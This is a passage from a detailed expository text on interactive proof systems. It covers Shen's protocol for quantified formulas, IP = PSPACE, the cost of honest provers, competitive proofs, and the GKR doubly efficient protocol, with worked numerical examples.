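| Lₓ | 82 + 39x | (−4)·82 + 5·20 = 75 | x = 30 | 40 |
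| L_y | 72 + 59y | (−19)·72 + 20·30 = 40 | y = 7 | 81 |

The verifier computes g(30, 7) = 210 + 174 = 384, which is 81 modulo 101, and accepts.

Suppose a cheating prover claims that some y equals every x. The correct first message is the constant 0, which fails the check for "there exists". The prover can instead send s = y, which passes because it takes the values 0 and 1 at y = 0 and y = 1. If the verifier then draws y = 10, the prover has to defend the claim that the correct polynomial equals 10 at that point, although it equals 0. The next operator is L_y, and the correct message y − y² would give 0 in the check, not the required 10. The prover has to lie again, for instance by sending 2y − y², which passes but agrees with the correct polynomial only at y = 0.

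This step also shows why the verifier must replace the old random value. If it kept y = 10, the prover could send 47y + 55y². That polynomial passes the check and equals 11 at y = 10, just as the correct polynomial does. The remaining claim would then be true, so the prover could answer honestly to the end.

### Counting rounds and errors

There are n quantifiers, and i linearizations follow the i-th of them. The number of rounds is therefore

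n + (1 + 2 + … + n) = n + n(n + 1)/2.

For the running example's 60 variables, the protocol takes 60 + 1,830 = 1,890 rounds, while a sumcheck over the same variables takes 60.

The error bound follows from the same argument as for sumcheck: in a round whose polynomial has degree at most d, a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most d/|F|. Katz adds up the degrees for the different kinds of round:

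- The n quantifier rounds have degree 1 and contribute n.
- The linearizations before the last quantifier number n(n − 1)/2. They have degree at most 2 and contribute n(n − 1).
- The last n linearizations act on g itself. If the formula has size m, the degree of g in each variable is at most m, so they contribute at most mn.

The total is n + n(n − 1) + mn = n² + mn, and a false claim survives with probability at most

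(n² + mn)/|F|.

With 60 variables and a formula of size 10,000, the numerator is 603,600, so the error is below one in three trillion in the field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements. The term mn is larger than necessary. The degrees of g in all the variables add up to at most the number of places where variables occur, so m can replace mn, which brings the error below one in 160 trillion.

The prover's messages are short. It sends 2 numbers in each quantifier round, 3 in each of the 1,770 earlier linearization rounds, and at most 10,060 in total over the last 60 linearization rounds. That makes at most 15,490 numbers, or about 118 kilobytes. The verifier makes 1,890 small checks and evaluates the formula's polynomial once.

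### From formulas to every problem in PSPACE

To use the protocol for another PSPACE problem, both parties first translate that problem into a quantified formula. Suppose a program's complete state fits into ℓ bits. The program then has at most 2^ℓ states, so if it halts, it does so within 2^ℓ steps. The translation builds formulas ψᵢ(A, B) that are true exactly when the program gets from state A to state B in at most 2ⁱ steps.

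A path of 2ⁱ⁺¹ steps has a midpoint Z, so ψᵢ₊₁(A, B) could say that some Z satisfies both ψᵢ(A, Z) and ψᵢ(Z, B). But this uses ψᵢ twice, and the formula would double in length at every level. Stockmeyer and Meyer's construction, as Mittmann's *IP = PSPACE* presents it, uses ψᵢ only once:

ψᵢ₊₁(A, B) = ∃Z ∀X ∀Y [if (X, Y) is (A, Z) or (Z, B), then ψᵢ(X, Y)].

Each level adds 3ℓ bits, so ℓ levels give about 3ℓ² variables. The quantifiers switch at every level, so a fixed number of switches is not enough. Theorists already knew that PSPACE contains every problem with an interactive proof, so Shamir's theorem implies that the two classes are equal.

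The translation is polynomial but expensive. A program with a state of 1,000 bits leads to about 3 million variables, and Shen's protocol would then take about 4.5 trillion rounds. David Mix Barrington and Alexis Maciel, in their lecture notes *IP = PSPACE*, avoid the formula and work with the program's steps directly. They define a polynomial PATHᵢ(α, β) that is 1 if the program gets from state α to state β in exactly 2ⁱ steps, and 0 if it doesn't. It satisfies

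PATHᵢ₊₁(α, β) = Σ PATHᵢ(α, γ)·PATHᵢ(γ, β),

where the sum runs over all states γ. A deterministic program has only one possible midpoint, so the sum is 0 or 1 and can take the place of "there exists". The product doesn't raise the degree in α or β, because α occurs only in the first factor and β only in the second. No linearization is necessary.

At each level, a sumcheck over the ℓ bits of γ reduces the claim to one about the product of PATHᵢ's values at two points. The prover then sends the restriction of PATHᵢ to the line through those points, which is a polynomial in one variable. The verifier uses it to check the product, then picks a random point on the line and continues with the claimed value of PATHᵢ there. After ℓ levels, only a claim about PATH₀ is left. PATH₀ describes a single step of the program, and the verifier can evaluate it itself.

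This takes ℓ(ℓ + 1) rounds, or about a million for a 1,000-bit state. The prover's polynomials have degree up to 2 in the sumcheck, since each bit of γ occurs in both factors, and up to 2ℓ along the line, although the notes describe them as linear. The error is therefore at most 4ℓ²/|F|, which is still below two in a trillion for 1,000 bits and the field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements.

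## What the honest prover must compute

The honest prover must decide the claim and answer the verifier's questions. In Shen's protocol for the running example, the answers consist of at most 15,490 numbers if the formula has size 10,000. The L operators limit the work of computing them by reducing polynomials to degree at most 1 in each variable. Such a polynomial is determined by its values when every variable is 0 or 1, and here those values are truth values. Computing each number takes at most 2⁶⁰ evaluations of the formula's polynomial, as many as exhaustive search needs. Proving the claim therefore takes at most 15,490 times as long as deciding it by exhaustive search, and much less if the prover stores values in tables.

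But brute force is a generous standard, because many claims are far easier to decide than that. Let h be any formula with 59 variables and let x be one more variable. The formula "x AND NOT x AND h" is unsatisfiable, as anyone can see at a glance. To prove it by sumcheck with x as the first variable, the prover has to send

s₁(X) = X(1 − X)·H,

where H is the number of assignments that satisfy h. Anyone who reads this message can recover H from its coefficients, so the prover must solve a #SAT problem to prove something obvious. Reordering the variables would rescue this particular prover, since with x last all the earlier messages are zero, but nobody knows an order that helps in general.

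A classical prover takes exponential time even in the best case. In *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT*, Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) see this as a possible reason why nobody had built practical tools on these protocols.

### The best strategy needs little memory

Polynomial memory is enough to play the prover's part as well as possible in any interactive proof. For a given claim, all the conversations that could take place with the verifier form a tree, with one branch for each possible message. A program can label the points of this tree from the ends backwards:

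- At the end of a conversation, the label is the number of coin strings that would make the verifier send exactly these messages and then accept.
- Where the verifier speaks next, the label is the sum of the labels one step further on.
- Where the prover speaks next, the label is the largest of those labels, and the message that leads to it is the best reply.

The label at the start, divided by the number of coin strings, is the highest probability with which any prover can get the claim accepted.

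In the protocol for showing that two networks differ, a verifier given three-node networks has 2 ways to pick one and 6 ways to shuffle it, which makes 12 coin strings. If the first network has one link and the second has two, the shuffled copy can be any of six networks, each produced by 2 coin strings. Both strings pick the same original network, so one reply is correct for both. The label at the start is therefore 6 × 2 = 12, and the best prover always succeeds. If both networks have one link, the shuffled copy can be any of only three networks. Each is produced by 4 coin strings, 2 for each original network, so either reply is correct for 2 of them. The label is then 3 × 2 = 6, and no prover succeeds more than half the time.

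*Lecture Notes 22* explains that the program can visit the conversations one at a time instead of storing the whole tree. It keeps only the current conversation, with a running sum or maximum for each message in it. The claim is true if the label at the start corresponds to a probability of at least 2/3, and false if the probability is at most 1/3. Every problem with an interactive proof is therefore in PSPACE, which is the easier half of IP = PSPACE. The same program also finds a cheating prover's best strategy when the claim is false.

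However, a program that needs little memory can still take a long time. A conversation in Shen's protocol for the running example consists of up to 17,380 field elements, or about a million bits. The sums and maxima for its 3,780 messages fit into only about 54 megabytes, but the tree could have around 2 to the power of a million ends, and the program has to visit all of them. Computing the honest answers directly is far faster, at 2⁶⁰ evaluations per number, but still takes exponential time.

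### Fast computations with expensive proofs

The overhead is worst when the statement to prove is that a fast program produced a certain result. Let T be the time that the program takes and S the memory it uses. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, put the prover's time in the protocols of Lund and colleagues and of Shamir at

2^Ω(S log S),

where Ω means that the exponent is at least some constant times S log S. With a constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, this is the same as S^S. For a program with 1,000 bits of memory it comes to 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps. T does not appear in the formula, so the prover faces this cost even if the program finishes after a million steps, in about a millisecond.

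Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, gives a higher figure for the same protocols, roughly 2 to the power S². The two figures are compatible because the 2026 figure is only a lower bound. The square is also expected, since translating the computation into a quantified formula produces about 3S² variables for the prover to run through. Barrington and Maciel's PATH polynomials avoid this translation, but a prover that tabulates them for all pairs of states still needs 2²ˢ entries, or 2²⁰⁰⁰ in the example, even though the program passes through only a million states.

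The problem is clearest for programs that use very little memory. A program in "logarithmic space" has a working memory S proportional to log n for an input of length n, which is only enough to remember a few positions in the input. It can't run for more than polynomial time without repeating a state. For n = 2²⁰, about a million, S is around 20, S^S is about 10²⁶, and 2 to the power S² is about 10¹²⁰. In general, these last two quantities are n^(log log n) and n^(log n), and both eventually exceed every fixed power of n. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) accordingly describes the earlier honest provers as super-polynomial even for problems in logarithmic space.

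The gap is smaller for a program that uses all the time its memory allows, so that T is about 2^S. If such a program has 1,000 bits of memory, S^S is only about T^10.

### A ceiling on fast provers

Some of the prover's computation is unavoidable, because a prover that is fast on every true claim would make the problem itself easy. Suppose the honest prover for some problem runs in polynomial time. The verifier can then run the prover's program itself and simulate the whole conversation, as Vadhan (2007) points out in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*. If the claim is true, the simulated conversation ends in acceptance with probability at least 2/3, by completeness. If the claim is false, that probability is at most 1/3, because soundness holds against every prover strategy, including the honest one. The problem is therefore in BPP, the class of problems that a randomized program can decide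 in polynomial time with an error of at most 1/3.

Cryptographers usually give the honest prover a secret that the verifier lacks. For instance, someone who multiplied two large primes knows the factors of the product and can use them to answer questions that would otherwise be infeasible to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum note that this makes sense when the prover created the input, but not when it comes from outside.

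Giving a polynomial-time prover a secret string only slightly enlarges the class of problems it can prove. If a secret string of polynomial length lets the prover run in polynomial time, the prover can send the string to the verifier, who then simulates the rest of the conversation. For a true claim, the right string leads to acceptance with probability at least 2/3. For a false claim, running the prover's program with any string is just another cheating strategy, so soundness still holds. Problems with proofs of this kind, where the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it with random coins, form the class MA, named after Merlin (the prover) and Arthur (the verifier). MA differs from NP only in allowing a randomized check.

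The secret can also be a whole program. Arvind, Kobler and Schuler, in *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, consider provers that are polynomial-size circuits, possibly a different one for each input length. Nobody needs to know how to construct such a circuit, and a neural network of polynomial size would count as one. But the prover can send the circuit as its first message, so the problem is again in MA. Some of these provers may still be useful, because if an NP problem has only a few yes-instances of each length, a circuit can contain a certificate for each, even if finding the certificates was infeasible.

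An honest prover for TQBF that runs in polynomial time, even with a secret for each formula, would therefore make PSPACE equal to MA. MA lies within the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so every game with polynomially many turns would reduce to a claim with only two blocks of quantifiers. Fast provers for all claims like the operator's, with three blocks, would collapse the hierarchy to its second level. Czerner and colleagues note that if a prover without a secret could show in polynomial time that any unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable, NP would be contained in BPP. Complexity theorists widely disbelieve these consequences, but nobody has disproved any of them.

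Knowing part of the secret may not help the prover much. The operator's recipe for choosing patches reduces the proof to a 40-round sumcheck, but the prover must still compute the messages, and doing so directly can require summing as many as 2³⁹ terms for a single value.

The ceiling applies only to provers that are fast on every true claim. Some unsatisfiable formulas with thousands of variables have short refutations that a solver finds quickly, and the ceiling does not rule out a prover that is also fast on those formulas. This possibility motivates building provers from solvers.

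The PSPACE upper bound also matters little when the prover runs in polynomial time, because the verifier could then run the prover's program itself, which puts the language in BPP. Interaction can still be worthwhile if the verifier has less time than the prover. A verifier limited to about n steps can't simulate a prover that takes n³, and doubly efficient protocols take advantage of this gap.

### Proving with an oracle for the same problem

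TQBF has no fast prover partly because it is hard to decide. To isolate the additional computation that proving requires, one can let the prover run in polynomial time with an oracle that decides the problem. Goldreich (1994), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, lists this among three ways to define an efficient prover. The other two let the prover run in polynomial time with the help of a secret, or in time polynomial in the time needed to decide the problem.

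In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) call an interactive proof competitive if the honest prover runs in randomized polynomial time and may ask an oracle whether any claim of the same kind is true. Cheating provers still have unlimited computing power.

Satisfiability has a competitive proof. The prover asks the oracle whether the formula is still satisfiable with the first variable set to 1. If so, it keeps that value. Otherwise, it sets the variable to 0. It then repeats this for each remaining variable. For a formula with 60 variables, the prover finds a satisfying assignment with 60 questions and sends it to the verifier. The protocol for different networks is also competitive, because the prover can learn whether the shuffled copy differs from the first network by asking the oracle one question.

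TQBF is also a favourable case, because someone who could decide every claim quickly could also prove every true claim quickly. Every bit of every number that the honest prover sends answers a yes-or-no question, such as "is the 17th bit of the second coefficient in this round equal to 1, given the random values so far?" A program can answer such a question in polynomial memory, so the question is in PSPACE. The prover translates it into a quantified formula and asks the TQBF oracle whether the formula is true. In the running example, this takes at most 15,490 × 61 questions, or about 945,000. These formulas are much longer than the original one, but only polynomially longer.

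This works because the prover's own calculations are in PSPACE. For some other problems, an oracle probably isn't enough. Bellare and Goldwasser prove that some problem in NP has no competitive interactive proof if, in doubly exponential time (2 to the power c·2ⁿ, for some constant c), nondeterministic machines can solve some problem that randomized machines can't. This assumption implies P ≠ NP.

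A problem with a nearly useless oracle shows how this can happen. It is the problem from the assumption, with input number k rewritten as a row of 2ᵏ ones. A running time that is doubly exponential in the original input length is polynomial in the new length, so the padded problem is in NP. But only 20 strings of up to a million symbols are inputs. The oracle's answers about them amount to 20 bits, so it could answer in only about a million ways.

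If this problem had a competitive proof, the verifier could simulate the honest prover with each of these possible oracles in turn. If the claim is true, the simulation with the real oracle ends in acceptance. If it is false, soundness applies whichever oracle is used, and repetition makes the error small enough to allow for a million attempts. The prover's questions may be longer than the claim, but the number of possible oracles is still polynomial. A randomized machine could therefore solve the padded problem in polynomial time, and hence the original problem in doubly exponential time, which contradicts the assumption.

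Bellare and Goldwasser propose a more natural candidate than this problem, which nobody would want to solve for its own sake. A number x that shares no factor greater than 1 with N is a quadratic residue modulo N if some square leaves remainder x when divided by N. For N = 15, the numbers to consider are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. Their squares leave remainders 1 and 4, so 1 and 4 are the quadratic residues.

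To check a claim that 2 is not a quadratic residue modulo 15, the verifier picks a random r coprime to 15, sends either r² or 2r² modulo 15, and asks which it sent. r² is always 1 or 4 and 2r² is always 2 or 8, so an honest prover needs only an oracle for residues to answer, which makes the proof competitive. If the prover falsely claimed that 4 is not a residue, r² and 4r² would each be 1 or 4 with equal probability, and it could only guess.

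The opposite claim, that x is a residue, has a short certificate: a square root of x. Yet in all the proofs Bellare and Goldwasser knew of, the prover has to be able to factor N, and nobody knew how to do that with an oracle that only recognizes residues. They do have a competitive proof for numbers N with a constant number of prime factors. Proving that none exists for general N is probably difficult, because it would also show that factoring doesn't reduce to recognizing residues.

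### What it takes to prove unsatisfiability

One query to a satisfiability oracle decides whether a formula is unsatisfiable. But a prover that uses sumcheck has to count satisfying assignments, even for a formula as simple as "x AND NOT x AND h". By Toda's theorem, a counting oracle is enough to decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, so it seems much stronger than a satisfiability oracle.

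Arvind and colleagues reduce the requirement from the exact count to its parity (whether it is odd or even). They combine a protocol by Babai and Fortnow with a theorem of Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. The verifier adds random constraints to the formula, each requiring a randomly chosen set of variables to contain either an even or an odd number of ones. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the count remains zero, which is even. If it is satisfiable, there is a fair chance that exactly one satisfying assignment meets all the constraints, and a cheating prover must then defend the false claim that the count is even. The verifier repeats this with different numbers of constraints.

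Toda's results show that an oracle for parity, with random coins, decides every problem in the hierarchy. Arvind and colleagues left open whether an oracle from any level of the hierarchy would be enough to prove unsatisfiability. This matters for the operator's claim because unsatisfiability is a special case of a claim with three blocks of quantifiers, so a competitive proof for all such claims would have answered the question. The oracle argument for TQBF doesn't carry over, because the counts the prover needs are not known to lie within the hierarchy.

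*On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT* (Mahmoody and Xiao, 2009) connects the case of a satisfiability oracle to program checking. A checker for satisfiability is a fast randomized program that uses another program, which is supposed to decide satisfiability but may be wrong. For each formula, the checker must, with high probability, either give the right answer or report an error. If the other program reports that a formula is satisfiable, the checker can use it to find an assignment bit by bit and then test that assignment. If it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, the checker needs some way to confirm this by running it on other formulas.

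A competitive proof of unsatisfiability would provide a checker for satisfiability, since the checker could play the verifier and use the program being checked as the prover's oracle. A checker could also work with a weaker proof, because the program's answers are fixed in advance, while a cheating prover can adapt its answers to the conversation. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan asked whether satisfiability has a checker. In the November 2010 revision of their paper, Mahmoody and Xiao describe the question as open for twenty years, with no widely held belief about the answer.

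Collision-resistant hash functions compress data so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Cryptographers would like to base the security of these functions on the hardness of NP alone. Haitner, Mahmoody and Xiao showed that if a reduction achieved this, even one that chooses its questions adaptively, unsatisfiability would have an interactive proof whose honest prover needs only random coins and an oracle for NP.

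## Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for efficient provers

Nobody knows how to solve TQBF or decide unsatisfiability quickly in general, so provers for these problems are slow no matter how they compute their answers. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum turned to computations that computers can carry out in practice. In their setting, a weak device sends a program and its input to a server, which returns a result. The server should be able to prove the result correct with little more work than running the program takes, and the device should be able to check the proof with far less work than running the program itself.

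One of their examples is SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers scanned radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life. A dishonest volunteer could skip a recording and report that it contained nothing. The paper's subtitle, *Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, borrows J. K. Rowling's word for people without magical powers, in contrast to the wizard Merlin.

### Limits on both parties

A protocol is doubly efficient if its honest prover runs in time polynomial in T, the time the computation takes, and its verifier runs in far less time than T. Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, uses a stricter definition, in which the prover runs in time polynomial in the input length and the verifier runs in almost linear time. Neither definition limits a cheating prover's computing power, so soundness doesn't depend on cryptography.

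Some doubly efficient proofs need no interaction. Suppose the claim is that a network contains t nodes that are all linked to one another, for some fixed t. The prover can try every group of t nodes in polynomial time and send the one it finds, and the verifier only has to check a few links. The claim that no such group exists has no obvious short certificate, but the prover can establish it with a single sumcheck.

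For example, suppose t = 3 and the network has 1,024 nodes, so each node number has 10 bits. Let A(x, y) be the polynomial of degree at most 1 in each bit that equals 1 if nodes x and y are linked and 0 if they aren't. The prover shows that A(x, y)·A(y, z)·A(x, z) sums to 0 over all triples. The sum has 2³⁰ terms, one for each triple a search would check, and the sumcheck takes 30 rounds. At the end, the verifier evaluates A at three points, each with one pass over the 2²⁰ entries in the network's table of links. These passes take about 3 million steps, compared with about a billion for searching all triples.

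Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol (GKR) achieves the same for every computation that a shallow circuit with a regular structure can carry out.

### Following one wire down the circuit

An arithmetic circuit consists of gates that each add or multiply two field elements. The gates form layers, and every gate takes its two inputs from the layer directly below. Layer 0 contains the output, and layer D contains the n inputs. The depth D is the number of steps the computation takes if all the gates in a layer work at the same time. The size s is the number of gates. Arithmetization turns a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates into an arithmetic circuit that is only a constant factor larger and deeper.

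A circuit of depth 2, working modulo 101, multiplies its inputs 3 and 2, multiplies its inputs 4 and 5, and adds the products 6 and 20 to get 26. Suppose a cheating prover claims that the output is 27. The verifier could ask for the two values that went into the output, then for the four values that went into those, and so on down to the inputs, which it knows. It would certainly find an error, but the number of values can double at every layer.

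Following one random wire at each gate would save work, but it fails for the same reason as following one random branch of a count. The prover can claim that the products are 6 and 21, which add up to 27. If the verifier follows the 6, it finds nothing wrong. If it follows the 21, the prover claims that this is 4 times 81, which is correct modulo 101. The verifier notices the lie only if it then checks the 81, so it catches the prover one time in four.

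Vasudevan (2021), in *Computational Efficiency and Delegation*, notes that for a circuit of depth D, the chance of catching a lie can be as low as 2⁻ᴰ. At depth 30 this is about one in a billion. The verifier would need around a billion repetitions to have a good chance of catching a lie, while evaluating a circuit with 30 layers of a million gates takes about 30 million steps.

### From one layer to the next

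GKR encodes the values of each layer as a polynomial, which Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, describes as adding an error-correcting code to the random walk down the circuit. Suppose a layer has 2ᵏ gates, so that k bits are enough to label them. Its low-degree extension Wᵢ is the polynomial in k variables that has degree at most 1 in each and equals the value of every gate at that gate's label. In the small circuit, the products 6 and 20 have the labels 0 and 1, which gives

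W₁(x) = 6 + 14x.

The inputs 3, 2, 4 and 5 have the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, which gives

W₂(u, v) = 3 + u − v + 2uv.

A single wrong gate value changes the polynomial almost everywhere, but the verifier can't evaluate the correct polynomial for an intermediate layer without all the gate values. In earlier work on related proof systems, the verifier could look up such values in a long string that the prover had fixed in advance. A single prover that answers questions one at a time hasn't fixed its answers in advance, so GKR makes it justify each value it gives with a value from the layer below.

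Two more polynomials describe the circuit's wiring. For gate labels a, b and c, addᵢ(a, b, c) is 1 if gate a in layer i adds the values of gates b and c in layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise. The polynomial multᵢ does the same for multiplication, and both have degree at most 1 in every variable. For every point z, including points that are not gate labels,

Wᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, b, c)·(Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c)·Wᵢ₊₁(b)·Wᵢ₊₁(c)],

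where the sum runs over all pairs of labels b and c in layer i + 1. If z is the label of a gate, only one term can be nonzero, and it applies that gate's operation to its two inputs. Both sides have degree at most 1 in each coordinate of z, so if they agree at all labels, they agree everywhere. Goldwasser and colleagues used a longer formula that also sums over the gates of layer i. Thaler (2017), in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, uses the version given here, which has only two thirds as many variables to sum over.

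The prover and the verifier now run a sumcheck on the right-hand side, which has 2k variables, each of degree at most 2. At the end, the verifier must evaluate the expression in square brackets at two random points b and c. It computes the wiring polynomials itself and asks the prover for Wᵢ₊₁(b) and Wᵢ₊₁(c). The sumcheck thus turns one claim about layer i into two claims about layer i + 1.

In the small circuit, the output gate adds gates 0 and 1, so its wiring polynomial is (1 − b)c. To prove that the output is 26, the prover first sends 26 − 12b − 14b², whose values at 0 and 1 are 26 and 0, which add up to 26. The verifier draws b = 3, where this polynomial equals 66 modulo 101. The prover sends −7c − 28c², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −35, which is 66 modulo 101. The verifier draws c = 5, where this polynomial equals 73 modulo 101. The prover states that W₁(3) = 48 and W₁(5) = 76.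 The verifier computes (1 − 3)·5·(48 + 76) = −1,240, which is also 73 modulo 101, and goes on to check the two claims about layer 1.

### Merging two claims into one

If every claim led to two new ones, the verifier would face 2³⁰ claims after 30 layers. GKR merges them along the straight line through b and c,

ℓ(t) = (1 − t)·b + t·c,

the same device that Lund and his co-authors had used to merge claims about two matrices. The prover sends the polynomial q(t) = Wᵢ₊₁(ℓ(t)), which has one variable and degree at most k. The verifier checks that q(0) and q(1) are the two values the prover stated, picks a random t, and continues with the single claim that Wᵢ₊₁(ℓ(t)) = q(t). If either stated value is wrong, q is not the correct polynomial, and at most k choices of t can hide the difference.

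For the two claims about W₁, the prover sends q(t) = 48 + 28t. The verifier draws t = 10, which leaves the claim that W₁(23) = 25. A four-round sumcheck then reduces this claim to two points of the input layer, say (2, 7) and (4, 1), where the prover claims the values 26 and 14. The line through them is (2 + 2t, 7 − 6t), and the prover sends q(t) = 26 + 12t − 24t². The verifier draws t = 3 and has to check that W₂(8, 90) = 48. It knows the inputs, so it computes W₂(8, 90) = 3 + 8 − 90 + 2·8·90 = 1,361, which is 48 modulo 101, and accepts.

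Many recent systems, including *zkComposer* (2026), which applies GKR to machine learning, merge the two claims with a random linear combination instead. After the prover states the values v₁ and v₂, the verifier picks a random α, and the next sumcheck proves that Wᵢ₊₁(b) + α·Wᵢ₊₁(c) = v₁ + α·v₂. If either value is wrong, at most one α makes this equation true. The prover also doesn't have to send q.

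Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, need this method for another reason. Existing proof systems for computations with real numbers, such as those of neural networks, round the numbers and then prove the rounded computation in a finite field, which doesn't directly show how close the output is to the exact one. Das and colleagues instead let both parties calculate approximately with complex numbers. Counting roots is then not enough for soundness, because a polynomial can be nonzero at a random point but so small that it looks like a rounding error. Their error bounds hold for points on the unit circle, and a random point on the line through two such points generally lies off the circle. A linear combination avoids this problem because it keeps the original two points. The protocol accepts outputs within a small distance of the exact result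 and rejects, with high probability, outputs beyond a larger distance.

### What the theorem promises

A cheating prover with a false output has to turn its false claim into a true one in some layer. With layers of 2ᵏ gates, the 2k rounds of a sumcheck give it a chance of at most 4k/|F|, and merging along a line adds at most k/|F|. Over D layers, the total error is therefore at most

5kD/|F|.

For circuits of size s and depth D that meet a condition on their wiring, the costs are as follows:

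- The honest prover runs in time polynomial in s.
- The verifier runs in time about n + D, up to factors polynomial in log s.
- The two parties exchange about D field elements, up to factors of the same kind.

The original theorem bounds the verifier's running time by n times a polynomial in D and log s, which is slightly weaker than the bound Thaler and Vasudevan state. An honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim.

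For a circuit with 30 layers of 2²⁰ gates (31,457,280 in total), each sumcheck takes 40 rounds and the whole proof takes 1,200. The prover sends three field elements per round and 21 for each merging polynomial. That makes 4,230 elements, or about 32 kilobytes in the field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements. The probability of error is below two in 10¹⁵. If the circuit has 2²⁰ inputs, the verifier's largest task is to evaluate the input polynomial at one point, which takes about a million multiplications. The verifier then does about a thirtieth of the work of running the circuit. With only a thousand inputs, the evaluation would take about a thousand multiplications, and the verifier would save much more work.

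The condition on the wiring is necessary because reading the whole circuit would take the verifier as long as doing the computation. The theorem requires the circuit to be log-space uniform, meaning that a program with memory proportional to log s can write out the circuit. Such a circuit has a short description even if it has billions of gates. In many practical cases the verifier can evaluate the wiring polynomials directly. Thaler lists matrix multiplication, pattern matching and the fast Fourier transform among the computations for which this takes time proportional to log s.

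If the circuit is irregular, the verifier can choose the random points and evaluate the wiring polynomials there before it knows the input, because the points depend only on its own coin tosses. This takes time polynomial in s, but the verifier only has to store a short list of results. It must use each list only once, because the first use reveals the points to the prover.

The class NC contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can solve, roughly those with fast parallel algorithms. For problems in the log-space uniform version of NC, GKR gives a polynomial-time prover and a verifier that runs in time almost linear in the input length. If the circuit's depth is close to its size, the verifier saves no time, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that it still needs only logarithmic memory for every problem in P. No protocol can meet Goldreich's strict definition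 for a problem that needs much more memory than the length of its input, because a problem with an almost linear-time verifier can be decided in almost linear memory by searching through all possible conversations. Vasudevan therefore considers it unlikely that every problem in P has such a proof.

### From cubic to linear provers

A prover whose running time is polynomial in s can still be far too slow. If it evaluates the sum for each message directly, it takes time proportional to s³, by Thaler's analysis. In the example with 2²⁰ gates per layer, the sumcheck for one layer runs over 2⁴⁰ pairs of labels. The prover needs about 3·2⁴⁰ evaluations, each with a pass over the gates of two layers. This takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ steps per layer, compared with only 31 million to run the entire circuit.

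Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Thaler removed most of this work in 2012. Of the 2⁴⁰ pairs of labels, only about 2²⁰ belong to actual gates, and the wiring polynomials are zero for the rest. The prover can therefore compute each message with one pass over the gates. With 40 rounds for each of the 30 layers, it visits gates about 1.3 billion times, or 40 times per gate. In general, the prover's time is proportional to s log s. Thaler later reduced it to time proportional to s for circuits that perform the same subcomputation many times on different data.

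A system called Libra achieved linear time for layered circuits in general in 2019, by splitting each sumcheck into two halves. For a layer of multiplication gates, the sum is

Σ Wᵢ₊₁(b)·h(b), with h(b) = Σ multᵢ(z, b, c)·Wᵢ₊₁(c),

where the first sum runs over b and the second over c. Each gate contributes to only one entry of the table for h, so one pass over the gates fills it. The prover then runs the first 20 rounds on two tables of 2²⁰ entries, halving them after each round. When the verifier has fixed b, the prover builds a similar table for c and does the same again. At 4.5 multiplications per term, the two halves take about nine multiplications per gate, plus the work of building the tables. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026), which verifies computations on encrypted numbers, adapts its linear-time prover from Libra.

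The slowdown in practice depends on the computation. ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR*, an undated company blog post, reports that for some applications, such as matrix multiplication, the prover takes less than ten times as long as a C++ program. But matrix multiplication is especially favourable. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns in the usual way takes 2³⁰ multiplications. To prove a claim about one point of the product's polynomial, the prover needs a sumcheck with only 1,024 terms, which it can set up in one pass over the matrices' 2²¹ entries. Circuits with irregular wiring have no such shortcut. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) uses GKR for a type of transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and treats each layer of the network as one layer of the circuit.

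The prover also needs memory, because it evaluates the circuit from the inputs up but proves it from the output down. Unless it recomputes some layers later, it has to store every gate's value before the first round. In the example with 31 million gates, this takes about 250 megabytes.

GKR also applies to the operator's alternating claim. In a circuit for the exhaustive search, 2⁶⁰ copies of φ feed into a tree of AND and OR gates with 60 levels, each a few arithmetic layers deep. The verifier can use the circuit's repetition to evaluate its wiring. A linear-time prover takes only a constant factor longer than the search, whereas the prover in Shen's protocol takes up to 15,490 times as long as the search.

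### Squaring the matrix of configurations

GKR also improves Shamir's theorem. A program that uses S bits of memory has at most about 2^S configurations. The matrix M has one row and one column for each configuration. The entry M[u, v] is 1 if u = v or if the program goes from u to v in one step, and 0 otherwise. Each entry depends on at most one bit of the input, so a circuit can compute M in a constant number of layers.

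Squaring the matrix, with OR in place of addition, doubles the length of the paths it records, as in Barrington and Maciel's PATH polynomials. After log T squarings, one entry shows whether the program reaches the accepting configuration from its starting one within T steps.

For one squaring, the circuit multiplies 2³ˢ pairs of entries and then combines 2^S products for every u and v, which takes a tree of depth about S. All the squarings together have a depth of about S log T and a size of 2^O(S), where O(S) means at most a constant times S. The wiring is simple, since the gate labelled (u, v, w) always multiplies the entries (u, w) and (w, v), and the verifier can evaluate its polynomials quickly without help. The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues then gives

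- prover time 2^O(S), and
- verifier time n times a polynomial in S.

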